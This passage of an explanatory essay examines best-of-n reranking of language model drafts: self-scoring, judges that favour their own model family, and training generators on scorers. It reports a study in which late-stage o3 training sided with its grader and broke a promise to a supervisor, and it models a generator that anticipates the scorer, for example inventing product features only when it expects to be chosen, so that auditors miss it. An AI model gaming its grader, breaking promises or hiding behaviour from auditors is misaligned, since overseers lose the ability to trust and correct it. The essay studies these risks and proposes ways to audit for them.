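These figures treat each kind of reply as a single output, whereas a real model assigns a probability to each exact text. Suppose the generator has 1,000 equally likely wordings for a plain answer but only ten stock phrases for flattery. Each plain wording then has a probability of 0.06% and each flattering phrase 3%, so the system will pick flattery whenever it is in the pool, even though the generator writes plain answers twice as often.

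Huang and colleagues saw something similar with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on school maths problems. The most likely drafts were often short and skipped the reasoning, so choosing the most likely one could become less accurate as the pool grew. But self-scoring usually helped. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of up to 50 drafts was always more accurate than taking one at random. It did not beat greedy decoding as consistently, which takes the most probable token at each step. The gains usually levelled off after 10 or 20 drafts, and when a model was poor at a task, its probabilities were a poor guide to which drafts were correct.

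Self-scoring adds no outside information. It can still help because a model can easily compute how probable a given answer is, whereas finding its most probable answer may be very hard. But when the generator's most probable answer is wrong, self-scoring makes that error more frequent.

Prompting a model to judge its own work has a similar weakness. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared ways of choosing among the same 12 answers from Qwen3-235B. In one, Qwen and three models from other developers each solved the problem separately, and the system chose their most common answer.

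| How the system chose | AIME 2024 (maths) | OlympiadBench (maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the 12 answers | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| The model scored its own answers | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Agreement within the panel | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect scorer | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

Self-scoring did worse than a simple vote on all three benchmarks, while the panel did better. The AIME gain was six problems out of 30, and the panel added ability as well as independence. Liu argues that independence matters most, because separately trained models tend to make different mistakes, so their votes spread across the wrong answers but agree on the right one. On science questions the models shared more misconceptions, and the panel gained less.

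A larger study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and also found that a scorer helps more when it differs from the generator. Accepting only the answers that a scorer approved helped least when a model checked its own work and most when the scorer came from another model family. Stronger models were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family. Favouritism may not be the reason, because a model that has already checked its work while writing has few errors left that it can find on a second look. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

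### Judges that favour their own kind

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates favouritism from good judgement by comparing how different models rank the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, out of a possible seven places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

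Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on a subset of the questions, so the judges were probably responding to style or reasoning rather than to a name. A model will tend to rate highly the answers that meet the standard it writes by, so the effect doesn't mean that the judges were wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so we can't tell whether a model's own ranking or the other judges' ranking is closer to what doctors think.

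*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect between models in the same family, using four older families of open-weight models. No model judged its own answers, but a family's answers still received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Writing from the same family was also more predictable to the judges, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this in the statistical model reduced the effect of family by 61%. The researchers don't treat this as proof of a cause, but it fits the idea that a judge model partly favors what it would have written itself, even when instructed to assess quality.

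The effect of a scorer's bonus for the generator's drafts depends on where the candidates come from. If one generator writes the whole pool, an equal bonus for every draft doesn't change their ranking. If the bonus is larger for drafts that are more typical of the generator, it produces sharpening.

When two generators supply the drafts, even a flat bonus for one of them affects which draft wins, and the effect grows with the number of drafts. Suppose the two write equally good replies, with scores that follow the same bell curve before the bonus, and the scorer favours the generator related to it just enough to prefer its reply in 55% of one-to-one contests. With 50 drafts from each, the related generator supplies the winner about 61% of the time. Replacing the other generator would therefore change less than its share of the drafts suggests.

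### Training the scorer's ranking into the generator

Training can build a scorer's preferences into the generator, even when the scorer has a completely separate origin. Sessa and colleagues train a generator to match its own best-of-n winners by combining two methods. In the first, the generator imitates winning drafts. In the second, it writes a draft, the system estimates the draft's score quantile by comparing it with drafts from the original generator, and training makes drafts with high quantiles more probable. Imitation alone can leave the generator's output too spread out, while the second method alone can make it too narrow. On a summarisation task, an equal mix brought the generator closer to the best-of-8 distribution by both measures they used. Ordinary reinforcement learning against a scorer has a broadly similar effect, but it usually depends on the size of the scores as well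 as their order.

Suppose that the shop trains its generator perfectly on best-of-4 winners and then discards the sales scorer. Now 53% of single drafts are flattering and only 13% are plain. The owner then installs a new scorer that reverses the old ranking, so that plain answers come first. Choosing from four drafts, this scorer would have returned a plain answer 97% of the time with the original generator, but does so only 43% of the time with the trained one. If the generator had been trained for a second round with the old scorer, the figure would be 0.1%, and the new scorer would need about 2,500 drafts per message to return a plain answer half the time.

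Swapping the scorers would now show that most of the system's behaviour comes from the generator. This is true of the current system, because the preference for selling is in the generator's weights, but that preference originally came from a scorer that the shop no longer uses. The training also makes the old scorer a poor check on the generator, because the drafts that became more common include ones that the scorer overrated.

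### Habits, or an aim to please the grader

Training on a scorer could leave the generator with fixed habits, such as flattering customers because flattery used to score well. It could also teach the generator a more general strategy of working out what its current scorer rewards and producing that. While the scorer stays the same, nobody can tell from the outputs which of these the generator learned. If the scorer changes and the generator learns of this, a generator with fixed habits will keep them, but one that works out what the scorer rewards will write something different.

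In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) based a test on this difference. They changed what copies of a model believed about its grader by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals, then measured whether their behaviour changed to match. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the copies had no example to imitate.

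The documents must describe the grader and the users as wanting opposite things. In early trials with documents about only one party, models tended to assume that other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users. The researchers also tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

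They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run that developed the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less during training, which makes it unlikely that the model merely became more easily swayed by documents.

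In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then got a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership were opposed.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
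|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These were intermediate stages, so the results are weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released. They come from one training run, the rise was uneven across tasks, and the researchers adjusted their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The method gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

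The test resembles the one that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents. By that standard, the late stage of o3 had something like the goal of satisfying its grader, at least on these tasks. The tendency was in the model's weights, but how it affected the model's behavior depended on the model's beliefs about an external grader.

Højmark and colleagues didn't study reranking, but their figures suggest what might happen if such a model served as a generator. Suppose an honest scorer picks from four independent drafts and always prefers one that keeps the promise. If the late-stage model believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, all four drafts would break the promise 57% of the time. If it believed the grader rewarded honesty, this would happen less than 0.01% of the time. The scorer is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the generator's belief about what its grader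 rewards.

### A generator that anticipates the choice

A generator might also have aims that conflict with the scorer's and write its drafts anticipating the scorer's choice. Political scientists and computer scientists have studied similar situations among people. Their models show what such a generator could achieve, but they don't show that any existing generator behaves this way.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered a committee with the sole power to propose a public budget. Voters can accept the proposal or reject it, in which case a fallback budget applies. Suppose that voters would like to spend 100 million, the fallback is 70 million, and the committee wants to spend as much as possible. Voters will accept any budget at least as close to 100 million as the fallback, so the committee proposes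 130 million and wins. If the fallback were 40 million, the committee could get 160 million. The voters make the final choice, but the committee gains from controlling their options, and it gains more when the fallback is worse for voters.

The shop could end up in the same position as the voters. Suppose the generator's supplier is paid by the word and has built it to aim for long replies. The scorer ranks drafts by how close they are to 100 words, and the shop sends a 40-word stock reply if no draft is closer to 100 than that. A generator with this information can make every draft 159 words long. The scorer will accept one of them, because it is 59 words from 100 and the stock reply is 60 words from it. Drawing 4,000 drafts instead of four makes no difference. By contrast, if lengths varied by chance around 120 words with a standard deviation of 40, the closest of 16 drafts would on average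 be within about four words of 100.

Swapping the scorer gives a misleading result here. If the new scorer prefers 150 words, the generator can win with a reply of up to 259, so raising the ideal by 50 words lengthens the replies by 100. Someone who measured only this change would conclude that the scorer controls length even more than in an ordinary system, although the customer never receives a reply of the length that either scorer prefers. A better fallback does more to bring replies close to the ideal. If the shop adds an unrelated generator's draft that is 10 words from the ideal, the long-winded generator must come within 10 words to win.

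The chooser is in a stronger position if the other party can't write whatever it likes. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg (2018) studied a chooser who sends an agent to look for options. The agent finds n independent random options and proposes only one. It may have its own preferences, but it can't invent options. The chooser announces in advance which options are acceptable. The Kleinbergs proved that a well-set threshold for acceptance gives the chooser, on average, at least half the value of seeing all n options and taking the best.

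Setting the threshold at half the expected value of the best option works. Call the threshold t, so the expected best value is 2t, and let p be the chance that at least one option reaches t. When that happens, the chooser gets at least t, however selfishly the agent picks, which contributes p × t to the chooser's expected value. If exactly one option reaches t, the agent has no choice to abuse, so the chooser also gets that option's excess over t. The options' expected excesses sum to at least 2t − t = t, and for each option the chance that no other reaches t is at least 1 − p, so the excesses contribute at least (1 − p) × t. The two contributions add up to at least t, which is half the expected best value.

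Suppose a generator privately considers four replies and shows the shop one, and each reply's worth to the shop is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shop could see all four and choose the best, it would get 0.8 on average. A generator that always shows the worst would give it 0.2. If the shop accepts only replies that meet a threshold of 0.4, this generator would show the worst reply that passes, and the shop would get 0.57 on average. Raising the threshold to 0.6 increases that to 0.65, although 13% of the time no reply passes and the shop gets nothing.

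The guarantee requires a scorer that measures worth correctly. Under ordinary best-of-n, a rare draft that the scorer wrongly rates as good enough is at most n times as common among the selected replies as among the generator's drafts. But a generator that can compose replies freely could search for the scorer's mistakes and put such a draft in every pool.

The formulas for best-of-n assume that every draft is drawn independently from one distribution that doesn't depend on the scorer or the number of drafts. A generator breaks this assumption if it anticipates the selection and changes its drafts accordingly. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 single drafts and finds no invented features. The usual calculation puts the rate below about 0.03%, so the best of 100 drafts should invent a feature in at most 3% of replies. But if the generator invents features only when it predicts that a sales scorer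 will choose, the assistant could invent one in every reply. Selection still multiplies the rate by at most n, but the rate that matters is the one among drafts written for the sales scorer, which the auditor never saw.

The drafts may also stop being independent of one another. Copies of one model that receive the same prompt can follow the same plan without communicating, so a pool of 100 drafts may contain only one idea. An auditor could look for both problems by comparing the working system's drafts, collected before the scorer chooses, with drafts the generator writes without information about a scorer. If the two sets differ, replacing the scorer may change the drafts as well as the choice among them.
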